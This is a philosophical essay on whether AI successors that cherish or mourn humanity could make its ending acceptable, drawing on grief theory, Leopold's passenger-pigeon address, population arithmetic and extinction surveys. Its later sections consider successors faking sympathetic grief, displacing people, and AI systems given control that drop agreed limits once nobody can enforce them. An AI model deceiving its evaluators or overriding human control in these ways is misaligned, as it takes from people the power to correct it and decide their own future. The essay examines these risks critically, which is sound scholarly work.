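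Whether successors have experiences matters more for some human concerns than for others. A mathematician who hopes that somebody will prove her conjecture may not mind if the prover feels nothing. But if a man discovered that his devoted wife had never felt anything for him or anyone else, he would think he had lost what he cared about most, even though nothing she did had changed. Successors without experiences could therefore keep our records and continue our research, but they probably could not give us much of what people want from being cherished.

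### Interests that outlast a life

Many of us believe that a person can have an interest in what happens after their death. If so, being valued by our successors might matter to us even though we would all be dead. Suppose a woman spends forty years compiling the first dictionary of a dying language, and her publisher burns the only copy the week after her funeral. Something seems to have gone badly for her, even though she feels nothing.

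It is hard to say who suffers the harm, and when. In *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), George Pitcher argues that the living person suffers it, not the corpse. The fire makes it true that, while she was alive, she was working on a dictionary nobody would ever use, but it does not cause anything in the past. Pitcher compares this to the world blowing up during the next American presidency, which would make it true now that the current president is the second-to-last.

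The philosopher Joel Feinberg adopted Pitcher's account in *Harm to Others*, published the same year. For Feinberg, having an interest in something means having a stake in how it turns out. The woman had such a stake in her dictionary, but not every passing wish, such as hoping a particular horse wins a race, creates one.

If they are right, successors could affect how well human lives had gone. Successors who used the dictionary would give her work readers. If they invented a flattering history in which human beings never kept slaves, they might please some of the dead but would fail the abolitionists, who had a stake in people knowing what slavery was. Successors could do nothing in this way for people who never cared what happened after they died.

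It is much harder to see how humanity as a whole could have such interests. Feinberg argued in 1974 that individual elephants can have interests but their species cannot, because a collection has no beliefs or desires of its own. A company or a scientific society may be different, because it has procedures for adopting aims and sticking to them. Humanity has never adopted an aim in this way. Even if some things are good for a species that has no desires, fame would hardly be one of them, since the dodo gains nothing from appearing in *Alice in Wonderland*.

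Still, a project can belong to many people without a single mind behind it. Levy tells his critics that one can believe in collective projects and still think that only individuals exist. Thousands of people have had a stake in whether anyone explains gravity, and successors who explained it would serve all those interests. But humanity would not have a further interest of its own.

### What being valued cannot excuse

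Being valued by successors can therefore make humanity's ending less bad. It can give the last generations a reason to go on working, and it can serve some of the interests of the dead. Some people believe that an empty world would be a loss beyond the harm of going extinct. On their view, successors who understood and continued what we had made would also prevent part of that loss. If only the harm of going extinct counts, successors help only to the extent that they make the last human lives better. On either view, the benefit is greater if the successors are conscious, and smaller for someone who cared mostly about her own descendants.

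Successors' admiration for humanity does not make ending it permissible. If a developer demolishes a family's house against their wishes, hanging a photograph of it in the lobby of his new hotel does not put that right. The photograph is better than nothing, and the family may be glad of it, but their complaint was that the house was theirs and they wanted to live in it. In the same way, anyone whom successors killed or drove out would have an objection that no amount of later admiration could answer.

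One contractualist objection to humanity freely choosing to end is that the last generation would despair at having nobody to follow it. Successors who really would carry on human work might weaken this objection by sparing people some of that despair. A lie about such successors might comfort people just as well, but it would wrong those who believed it.

The promise of being valued could also do harm. Scheffler points out that belief in a personal afterlife may reconcile people too easily to the disappearance of life on Earth, and so make preventing it seem less urgent. Belief in grateful successors could likewise make people take less care to prevent human extinction.

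Successors who cherished humanity would also be unlikely to want it gone. If they coexisted with us, they would see reasons to help us survive. They might accept our extinction if we had chosen it or if nobody could prevent it. But if they pressed us to make way for them while promising to treasure our memory, we would have good reason to doubt that they cherished us.

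## What it would mean for successors to mourn humanity

Successors who cherished humanity would presumably mourn it, as people have mourned another species. Passenger pigeons were once the most abundant birds in North America. According to the Aldo Leopold Foundation's *A Monument for a Lost Bird* (2014), nineteenth-century commercial hunters drove them to extinction, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. In 1947 bird lovers dedicated a monument to the species in a Wisconsin park, and the ecologist Aldo Leopold gave the address.

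Leopold called it "a new thing under the sun" for one species to mourn the death of another. He said the hunter who killed the last mammoth thought only of steaks, and the sailor who clubbed the last auk thought of nothing at all. "Had the funeral been ours," he said, "the pigeons would hardly have mourned us." American Heritage's *Tribute To A Feathered Tempest* (2026) reprints much of the speech, including his remark that pigeons in books cannot dive out of a cloud or breakfast on new-mown wheat in Minnesota. Good records of the birds in books and museums did not console him for their loss.

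Leopold also thought that mourning the pigeons was objective evidence of human superiority over the beasts. Van Dooren (2014), in *Flight Ways*, a study of birds near extinction, distrusts such claims because other animals seem to grieve too. When only a few Hawaiian crows were left in the wild, one lost its mate and cried out for weeks. In Colorado, the ethologist Marc Bekoff watched magpies lay grass beside a dead magpie, though nobody knows what they meant by it. These birds were responding to the deaths of their own kind, so Leopold could still be right that mourning another species is new, but the gap between humans and other animals is narrower than he thought.

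Van Dooren argues that few people mourn extinctions because grief requires a shared world, and people who think of themselves as separate from nature do not notice how much they share with crows. Each creature must have come to matter in the other's life, which takes more than living nearby. If this is right, successors who had grown up, worked and quarrelled with people would be far more likely to mourn us than successors who knew us only from our ruins.

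Stories can make up for some of the distance. Nobody under thirty-two in Leopold's audience had lived at the same time as a passenger pigeon, but he could still make them sorry that the flocks were gone. He described the flocks, which van Dooren points out had disappeared long before the last bird died in its cage. Successors might likewise date the loss of humanity from the end of its last cities or its last school, even if a few people lived on for decades.

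### When grief fits

An emotion is fitting when it matches its object, as fear matches a real danger and grief matches a real loss. If a woman grieves for her brother because she wrongly believes he has drowned, her grief is understandable but not fitting.

In *Grief*, the blogger shizhenxie (2026) summarises how the philosopher Michael Cholbi applies this idea in *Grief: A Philosophical Guide*. Cholbi thinks grief is "contingently rational", meaning that it is rational when it is the right response to its object. He rejects both the view that grief is always irrational and the view that reason has nothing to do with it.

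Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, compares grief with a fever. If he had discovered that his mother was still alive, the discovery itself would have ended his grief. No discovery could end a fever in that way, because a fever is not a response to reasons. Someone who grieves can always sensibly ask what the loss is, even if it turns out that there isn't one.

Philosophers disagree about what people grieve for. Cholbi holds that we grieve for those in whom we have invested our practical identities, the commitments and aims that guide our choices. These people can include public figures we have never met, as the University of Edinburgh's *Grief* explains. In *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness*, Cholbi identifies the object of grief as the loss of the relationship as it was before the death. Marušić thinks this confuses the object of grief with what explains our reasons to grieve.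 His relationship with his mother explains why he had more reason to grieve than a stranger did, but he was grieving for her, not for the relationship. He also agrees with a reviewer that it can be reasonable to feel grief at a photograph of a dead child one never knew.

On Cholbi's account, successors would be mourning a change in their own lives, while on Marušić's they could be mourning us. Most people who hope for mourners surely have the second in mind, and the photograph suggests that successors could grieve this way without having met a human being.

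### Why it fades

Marušić's mother died suddenly in 2007, at 55. He expected the pain to last, but within a few weeks he was living more or less as before. This puzzled him because her death was his reason for grieving, and that reason had not changed, so it seemed he should have gone on grieving just as much. Yet he does not think he was wrong to stop.

The obvious explanation for why grief fades is that people have to get on with their lives. Marušić accepts this, but he doesn't think it gives the griever a reason to grieve less. He had not been grieving for his own good, so the harm grief did him had no bearing on whether there was something to grieve about. Martha Nussbaum suggests that mourners get used to the death and that the dead gradually become less central to their lives. Marušić thinks there is some truth in this too, but his grief faded much faster than his love. He concludes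 that the puzzle has no solution, though he thinks there are principled reasons for that.

His experience is common. In *Love and Death*, the philosopher Dan Moller (2007) reviews psychological research on people who have lost a husband or wife. In one study, nearly half the participants did not become even mildly depressed. In another, bereavement had a significant effect on symptoms of depression only at two months. Some people never recover, but about one in ten become markedly happier.

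Moller finds this sad as well as encouraging. He suggests that emotions work somewhat like sense organs that let us perceive how much things matter. If so, recovering quickly makes people lose sight of what they have lost, and their resilience is a useful kind of blindness. In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, the philosopher Aaron Smuts objects that this misses our real worry, which is that we will stop caring about the person we loved. Marušić's case suggests that neither has to happen. He no longer grieves, but he still loves his mother and knows what her death took away.

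Successors might therefore mourn humanity for a century and then stop. That would not show that they had never cared about us, or that the loss had become smaller. The loss of the passenger pigeon does not shrink as fewer people think about it. A good parent does not want her children to be as unhappy forty years after her funeral as they were that day, and people could reasonably want their successors' grief to fade too.

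### Scaffolding and parents

Scaffolding and an infant's parent are both needed only for a time, but people mourn only the parent. Builders taking scaffolding down may feel pleased, or a little sorry that the job is over, but it would be odd for them to mourn the scaffolding itself.

The difference cannot be that the parent was more useful. A man of fifty who buries his mother may have needed nothing from her for thirty years, and if she needed a lot from him, her death may make his life easier. He grieves because she was always more to him than a means of growing up. If he had valued her only for what she did for him, he would have no more reason to grieve than the builders have.

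Moller suggests, less comfortingly, that people may matter to each other mainly in roles that someone else can fill. A baseball team can lose a clever left-handed pitcher and do just as well with another, because it needs someone who wins games. Widows and widowers who are young enough often remarry within a few years. Moller takes this as a sign that husbands and wives may need each other desperately, but mainly as companions and lovers.

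They may well need each other in that way, but it doesn't follow that this is all they value in each other. A widower who has happily remarried has filled the role, yet he may still cry when he finds his first wife's handwriting in a cookbook. He would have no reason to cry if he had valued her only as a companion, since he has a new one.

The same test would apply to successors. If they missed human beings only until other machines took over the repairs, they valued us only as scaffolding. If they grieved even though they had stopped needing us long before we disappeared, they valued us as more than a means. But their grief would not make us more than a means. Humanity would have had the same value if nobody had mourned it, just as a mother is no less valuable because her children are too selfish to come to her funeral.

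### What mourning cannot show

The argument reconstructed below explains why people who worry about humanity's end should not conclude that it wouldn't be so bad if our successors grieved for us. They might find that grief reassuring because it would suggest that tender-hearted minds had been left in charge.

1. Grief is fitting only if it responds to a real loss.
2. So if successors are right to mourn humanity's end, that end was a real loss.
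3. Equally, if humanity's end was no loss, successors who mourn it are mistaken.
4. If their mourning is right, the ending was not harmless.
5. If their mourning is mistaken, it cannot show anything about the ending.
6. So their mourning cannot show that the ending was harmless.

Anyone who both promises that nobody will lose anything and promises that successors will rightly grieve has to give up one of the promises.

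One could resist the argument by asking whose loss it was. On Cholbi's account of grief, successors might miss our company as a widower misses his wife's conversation. Their grief would then fit a loss of their own, even if a world without humans were no loss to anyone else. Humanity's end would still do harm, but the harm would be to the successors. Someone who holds an equivalence view, and so sees nothing bad in being extinct, could accept this, and could also accept that successors were right to grieve for each person who had died. But they could not accept that successors should grieve, for humanity's sake, that there were no more people.

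The argument also leaves open whether the loss was worth it. Leopold's listeners had better houses, food and clothes than their grandparents, and he traced these comforts to the same efforts that had destroyed the pigeons. He wondered whether people grieved because they were not sure they had gained by the exchange. But people can grieve even when they are sure they have gained. A family that emigrates to escape a famine may never regret leaving and still weep for its village. So a successionist can consistently say that humanity's end would be a real loss that successors should mourn, and that the gain would be greater. The successionist would still have to show that the gain would be greater, and the successors' mourning would not be evidence of that.

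### A death in old age

Mourning also does not imply that anyone did something wrong. Suppose a woman dies in her sleep at ninety-six. Her children are right to grieve, because they loved her and she is gone, even though no one failed in a duty to keep her alive.

Marušić's account explains why their grief still fits. He was sorry that his mother died too young, but he grieved chiefly over the fact that she was dead, and that is equally true of someone who dies very old. Simone de Beauvoir goes further in her memoir of her own mother's death, quoted in Psyche's *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*: "All men must die: but for every man his death is an accident". An old person's death is easier to accept than a young person's, but it is still a loss.

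Leopold took a similar view of the pigeons. Some people told him that mourning them was mere nostalgia, since farmers would eventually have had to kill them to protect their crops. He still mourned them, even though he partly agreed about the outcome. He thought the species could live only in enormous flocks and could not have survived much thinning of its numbers or its forests.

Successors could mourn humanity even if it had ended without anyone failing in an obligation, for example because people had freely stopped having children. Their grief would be compatible with the judgement that people had been entitled to stop, but it would not support that judgement, since people also grieve for murder victims. To judge whether anyone had done wrong, successors would have to look at how humanity ended.

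### Whether mourners make good successors

An ability to mourn humanity might still be evidence of successors' character, because grieving for another species requires recognising value outside oneself. Few people would want to hand the world to minds that could not do that.

But the history of Leopold's own species shows that being able to grieve does not always prevent an extinction. Human beings mourned the passenger pigeon only after they had wiped it out. The hunters were already capable of grief, since they presumably wept at their own parents' funerals, but this did not stop them from killing the birds. A successor might also be capable of mourning us and not start until we were extinct.

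A lack of mourning would not prove that successors are bad, either. Moller imagines a species he calls the Super-resilient, who would make great sacrifices for their husbands and wives but shrug and see what is on television when one of them dies. Most of us find them disturbing, but someone choosing between neighbours might sensibly prefer them to a species that holds magnificent funerals but neglects people while they are alive.

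Nobody could also observe successors mourning humanity until it was too late to use the evidence. Before then, people could only watch how successors responded to smaller losses, such as the death of a person they had worked with, and signs of grief are easy to imitate. In the earlier model of waiting for a test, the chance of good successors started at 0.6 and had to exceed 0.875 before it made sense to stop waiting. Suppose nine in ten good successors would show signs of grief. If only one in ten bad ones showed them too, seeing the signs would raise the chance to about 0.93. If six in ten bad ones showed them, because their builders had trained them to seem sympathetic, the chance would rise only to about 0.69.

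Sacrifices that successors made for living people would be better evidence that they cared about humanity than anything they said in mourning the dead, since they could say it without giving anything up.

### Grief that builders put there

If builders deliberately made successors that would grieve for us, the grief could still be real. Human grief has a somewhat similar origin. Evolution gave people the capacity for it, presumably because creatures who formed strong attachments left more descendants, and nobody thinks a widow's grief is fake for that reason.

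Van Dooren makes the same point about crows. The biologist John Marzluff has several times put a dead crow out in the open and watched other crows gather around it and scold. He thinks they are learning that the place is dangerous. Van Dooren replies that this may explain why such gatherings evolved but not why any particular crow comes, and that a crow that felt grief or fear might learn the lesson better.

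The Psyche essay approaches the question through an imaginary designer who is inventing a character. The designer would make the character sensitive enough to grieve when its friends died, since otherwise it would have no friends, but would not make it grieve forever. This explains well why the character grieves as it does, but it is irrelevant from the character's point of view, because the character is thinking about its dead friend and not about the advantages of resilience.

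The builders' reason for putting grief into a successor can therefore differ from the successor's reason for grieving. The builders may have been vain or afraid of being forgotten, while the successor may grieve because there used to be people and now there are none. To count as grief, the successor's response must be sensitive to reasons, as Marušić's grief was and a fever is not. A machine might play a funeral march every year on the anniversary of the last human death. If it would go on playing the march even after a thousand people walked out of a bunker, it would not be grieving. It might be grieving if it would instead stop at once and run to meet them, at least if grief does not require feelings that machines lack.

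If a successor would grieve for us no matter what it learned about us, its grief would be poor evidence of our worth, even if we deserved it. If people had tormented the successor for decades and it still mourned their disappearance unconditionally, its sorrow would look more like the result of tampering than a response to what they were.

Builders who cared about their successors would also limit how much those successors grieve. Moller's other imaginary species, the Sub-resilient, feel a death as sharply after half a century as they did after half an hour, and they are extremely unhappy. Machines might last for thousands of years, and it would be cruel to make them spend that time in mourning so that we could feel important now.

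### Mourning what one has destroyed

In the 1989 essay "Imperialist Nostalgia", the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo described people who mourn what they themselves have changed or destroyed. He meant the agents of colonialism, including anthropologists, who often felt a real longing for the ways of life they had helped to end. He compared them to a man who kills someone and then mourns the victim. Rosaldo thought such longing makes the mourner look innocent and so helps conceal what he has done.

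Mourners can be sincere and still share responsibility for the death they mourn. Bowdoin College's *Death of a species* quotes Leopold telling his listeners that their genuine sorrow tempted them to believe they had played no part in the pigeon's end. He said their grandfathers, who did the killing, had acted as their agents, out of a conviction that multiplying people and comforts mattered more than the beauty of the land.

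This is a reason to be careful when someone suggests that people should accept humanity's end because their successors will grieve. Ordinarily, the grief a death would cause is a reason to prevent it. If a doctor tells a woman that an operation would give her ten more good years, the grief her children would feel if she died sooner is a reason to have it. It would be strange for the children to tell her not to bother because they would miss her, and if they also stood to inherit her house, she might doubt their advice.

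Expecting to be mourned can comfort people when nothing more can be done. A dying man may be glad to know that his friends will miss him, and the last human beings might find similar comfort. But grief that starts too early can do damage. According to shizhenxie, Cholbi warns that relatives who grieve in advance may make irrational medical decisions for someone who is dying. In the nineteenth century, many settlers spoke sorrowfully of native peoples as doomed races while taking their land, which made a policy sound inevitable. People who speak tenderly of humanity's passing while working to bring it about could do the same.

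Mourning does not make amends. A driver who has knocked down a cyclist can be heartbroken and still owe her an apology, her hospital bills and more careful driving. If she has died, he can do something for her family. Successors who had wiped out humanity would have nobody left to apologise to or compensate. They could still tell the truth about what happened, which the dead might have wanted, and behave differently afterwards.

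Van Dooren thinks that this second part is what mourning is for. American crows may stay away for more than two years from a place where another crow was killed, and some change their flight paths to avoid it. He asks how people can watch whole species disappear and change so little. Successors who took their own grief seriously might decide never again to treat weaker creatures as they had treated us, and chimpanzees or whales might be much better off. That would be good, but it would benefit those animals and not the human beings who had been wronged.

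Successors made long after such a conquest would be in the position of Leopold's audience. They would have killed nobody, but they would benefit from the killing. They could mourn us sincerely, as his listeners mourned the pigeons, but they would still have to admit that they had the Earth to themselves because others had killed us.

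## How, when and by whose decision humanity could permissibly end

Even if humanity has no duty to last forever, whether it may end would still depend on how it ended. Nobody has to keep a family farm going indefinitely, but a neighbour who wants the land may not shoot the farmers or divert their stream.

Humanity could end in at least four ways. Someone could kill everybody, stronger minds could displace people, people could choose to have no children, or their descendants could gradually become something else.

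### Killing, displacement and change

Killing everybody is the easiest route to judge, because every victim would have a claim against it. Most people who want humanity to end reject it. Torres explains that David Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the latter, through childlessness. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also rejects killing, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". A rare exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humanity a cancer on the biosphere and wants a few people to kill everyone.

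Torres describes killing-extinction as roughly involuntary and dying-extinction as roughly voluntary, but an extinction can be involuntary without any killing. If a government secretly made everyone infertile by adding a drug to the water, nobody would die early, but the government would have wronged everyone who wanted children.

Stronger minds could also displace people without killing them. They might outbid humans for land, energy and food until hardly any couple could afford to raise a child. The last people would die of old age and would have had children if they could, even though their extinction might look like a choice. Costs can influence a choice without forcing it. Many couples today have one child rather than two because houses cost so much, and nobody has necessarily wronged them. Displacement wrongs people when it takes away things they were entitled to keep, which surely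 include enough of the Earth to raise a family on.

Gradual change need not leave anyone childless. Parents might alter their children's genes a little in each generation. The children could not consent to this, but no child consents to its genes. The people most likely to have a complaint are those who refuse to change. If nineteen people in twenty no longer needed sleep, employers might design every job for them, and medical schools might stop teaching how to treat unmodified bodies. The unmodified minority could then die out without having chosen to. The change would be much easier to defend if they could still earn a living, see a doctor and have children like themselves.

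Voluntary childlessness raises the fewest objections, provided it really is voluntary. If Torres's persuasive machine used good arguments that people could check to convince everyone not to have children, they would have decided for themselves. If it controlled everything they read and heard, their agreement would be worth little, even if nobody had threatened them.

### An ending that takes centuries

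Humanity could die out even if most people went on having children. As Torres notes, a population eventually disappears if its fertility stays below replacement. Suppose there are 8 billion people and each generation is 0.6 times the size of the last, which means about 1.25 children per woman, more than South Korea's current rate. In the table, everyone now alive counts as one generation, and generations are 28 years apart.

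| Generations from now | Years from now | People in that generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 billion |
| 5 | 140 | 622 million |
| 10 | 280 | 48 million |
| 20 | 560 | 292,000 |
| 24 | 672 | 37,900 |
| 35 | 980 | 138 |

Torres gives two figures for the smallest population that could persist, 40,000 and 150, but cites no source for either. The population would fall below 40,000 after about 670 years and below 150 after about 980.

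For most of that time, people could change their minds. After 280 years there would still be about as many people as now live in Spain, and they could stop the decline by having slightly more than two children per couple. Nothing would prevent them from reversing it, though this might be harder than it sounds, since people who have grown up without brothers, sisters or cousins may not want large families, and small towns may have closed their schools.

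No single generation could therefore choose this ending for everyone after it. The population would fall below 40,000 only if twenty-four generations in a row had too few children. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of all twenty-four doing so would be only about 8 per cent. About 12 billion more people would be born during the decline, and each of them could help to continue or reverse it. A massacre would need only one decision by a few people, and nobody could undo it.

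### Majorities and those who refuse

If 60 per cent of the world's adults voted for humanity to end, the vote would give them no authority over anybody else. Majorities may settle questions that need one answer for everybody, such as which side of the road to drive on, but people can make different choices about having children, and those who voted for extinction could choose to have none.

A very small minority could keep the species going. Five people in every million would be 40,000 people today, enough even by Torres's higher figure if they could live near one another. Such a minority might also grow. Suppose 8 million people, one in a thousand, refuse to join the decline shown in the table, and each of their generations is 1.2 times the size of the last. If their descendants do the same, they will number about 50 million after 280 years and slightly outnumber everybody else. A voluntary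 ending would therefore require nearly everyone to agree, including the groups most attached to having children. If the majority forced the others to stop having children, the ending would no longer be voluntary.

Leaving the minority alone may not be enough. By 1930, emigration had helped reduce the population of St Kilda, a group of remote Scottish islands, to 36. Too few young men remained to do the heavy work, and the islanders asked the government to take them to the mainland. Those who had left earlier had every right to go, but their leaving made it very hard for the others to stay.

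If most of humanity were dying out, those who wanted to continue could be in a similar position. A population of 40,000 could not run today's hospitals or make most of today's medicines. The majority would not be obliged to have more children for their sake, because raising an unwanted child is too great a burden to demand. But it could help them settle together, leave them good land and tools, and teach them skills that a small society could maintain. This would be a very small burden on a shrinking majority, so refusing would be hard to excuse.

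Even unanimous agreement among adults would not be enough to end humanity permissibly. If every adult decided today to have no more children, about two billion people would still be too young to have agreed. When they grew up, they could have children of their own. The adults could prevent that only by sterilising them, which would be a terrible wrong.

### Developers and Shiller's answer

A few developers have even less authority to decide for the species. In 2015, the year he co-founded the AI company OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". People may take great risks with their own lives, as mountaineers do, but a project with a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone has an expected death toll of 8 million, nearly all of them people who had no part in it.

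The developers could point out that everyone imposes some risks on others. Drivers do not ask each pedestrian for permission, and aeroplanes fly over the houses of people who never fly. These risks are acceptable partly because they are small, people share the benefits, and governments that answer to the public set the rules. A company that risked human extinction would need to be under at least as much public control. Even the public could not authorise it to build minds meant to kill or displace the people who objected.

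Derek Shiller's condition that nobody should force humanity to give way makes replacement much less objectionable. It would protect people who want human children, as long as "force" includes making human life unaffordable. But it also makes complete replacement unlikely, because humanity might never end if even one person in a thousand refused and was free to have a large family. Every human community that stayed would also need some of the planet's resources, and the gain Shiller hopes for comes from giving those resources to artificial creatures.

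### What the last generation would bear

If births stopped everywhere tomorrow and never resumed, today's babies would be the last people, with nobody younger to look after them in old age. They would suffer most from the decision, and they would be the only people alive who could not have had a say in it.

Benatar's proposal for a phased extinction would reduce this burden by creating some new people, but providing more help for the old requires more births. In the population example, every 100 people have 60 in the next generation to help them when they are old, and the decline requires 12 billion further births. If each generation were only 0.2 times the size of the last, there would be 2 billion further births, but only 20 younger people for every 100 older ones. Benatar thinks that being born is always a harm, so he would have to weigh the harm to the people created against the suffering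 they would relieve. Most people think that many lives are worth living, so they would find the slower decline easier to accept. They might still object if parents had children only to provide nurses for the old.

Under either rate of decline, some people will eventually be born too late to choose. The 138 people in the last row of the table might long for grandchildren but be too few for their descendants to survive. Earlier generations would have put them in this position, though not by force. Nobody knows exactly how many people are enough, so it would be prudent to decide by the time the population falls to 40,000. Waiting until only 150 people remained would allow about three more centuries, but by then it might be too late.

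People would also have work to finish before they could responsibly disappear. They would have to shut down the nuclear reactors, destroy the stores of dangerous viruses and stop breeding animals that cannot live without human care. They would also have to make sure that any artificial minds they had made that depended on them could manage alone. If they were ending humanity to make room for successors, they would have reason to wait until they could tell whether the successors were good.

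### What people say about extinction

Psychologists have studied how bad people think extinction would be, which is not quite the same as whether it could be permissible. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Derek Parfit's comparison on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 per cent, rather than Parfit's 99, to make recovery more plausible.

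Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The researchers randomly assigned participants to this version or one of four others.

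| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophes kill zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophes make people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| Catastrophes kill people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Catastrophes kill people, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

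Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims, and so see near-extinction as almost as bad as extinction. The infertility version fits this explanation, because extinction stands out more when the catastrophe kills nobody. But the effect was clear only in Britain; in the American sample, the difference from the basic version narrowly missed statistical significance. The infertility was also involuntary, so the study did not test what people would think if everyone freely chose not to have children.

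A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers doubt that the answers to the basic version reflect people's considered views. People who had already thought a lot about the subject answered very differently. Of 28 people who saw the basic version, gave the usual ranking and named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Reflection may lead people to that view, or people who already hold it may join the cause.

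A separate group of 183 Americans answered a question closer to permissibility, whether they had a moral obligation to prevent human extinction. Their average answer was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant "definitely yes". They were much less sure that adding a happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.5 on a similar scale. Some of them may therefore have had reasons for preserving humanity other than the happiness of future people.

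Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American groups and one Chinese group, 579 people in all. In each group, between 66 and 70 per cent thought human extinction within about a century would be bad, between 6 and 10 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad. This does not show that they would object to humanity dying out by choice, because a painless catastrophe still kills people who want to live.

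According to Daily Nous, Torres opened a survey of philosophers' views on human extinction in 2021, with about 50 questions and an announcement that raised the possibility of an entirely voluntary extinction. Torres does not seem to have published the results. Most of the questions concerned what the survey called terminal extinction, which leaves no successors, so the answers would be of little use in judging whether humanity may end by giving way to other minds. One respondent complained that "good", in a question about whether a world without humanity would be good, could mean either good in itself or better than a world with people.

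### Handing over decisions without ending humanity

People could also give up control of the future and go on living in it, as could happen under the handover to AI that Bentham's Bulldog recommends in a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Part of the case for the handover is that AI systems that reflect on morality could become kinder and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle crises that leave no time for a human committee to decide.

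Much of the essay's argument concerns how much value people might otherwise waste. It compares three futures. In the first, AI discovers the correct moral view and uses the world's resources accordingly. In the second, it follows a fair compromise among reasonable views. In the third, nobody guides the world by any particular set of values, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second future would be worth less than a tenth as much as the first, and the third less than a tenth as much as the second. If so, keeping things as they are could waste more than 99 per cent of what the future might have been worth.

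These guesses depend heavily on the value of creating vast numbers of happy digital minds in distant space. Someone who thinks adding happy lives does not make the world better would see much less to gain. Bentham's Bulldog replies that some versions of that view could still allow for digital minds, and that a compromise would give weight to every reasonable view. That is fair, but the figures remain just as speculative.

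The essay also considers whether the handover would disenfranchise people. Voters already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and few people object to children being unable to vote. Digital minds might vastly outnumber people, and human governments could easily neglect them. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that the handover might greatly benefit billions of minds for every human who lost political power, and doubts that voting is valuable enough in itself to outweigh that benefit.

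None of this requires humanity to end. People can hand over nearly every important decision and still expect to survive, as airline passengers do with a pilot. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a division of space in which humans would keep full control of the solar system and could live well there for as long as they wanted.

But handing over decisions could make it easier for someone else to end humanity later. AI systems told to do whatever was best might conclude that the solar system would support more happiness without humans. If benefits to billions of digital minds can outweigh one person's vote, they might also outweigh that person's chance to have children. Bentham's Bulldog does not argue that they could, and the proposed division of space is meant to avoid the conflict. That division would protect people only if the AI systems kept to it once nobody could force them to.

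Bentham's Bulldog recommends a legal process through which people could reverse an early handover and take back control. Another proposed safeguard would require AI systems from several companies to agree before acting. But Bentham's Bulldog is wary of letting people overrule better decision-makers, and compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The comparison works when everyone has the same aim, as Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, but it works less well for decisions about people's own lives. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it.

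People could therefore hand over many decisions and keep this one. Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a gradual handover would include some definite steps, such as giving AI control of the legal system. Before taking such a step, people could insist on protections that no later vote could remove. People would need these protections if digital minds gained the vote and came to outnumber them. A majority of digital minds, like a human majority, would have no right to stop a minority from having children.
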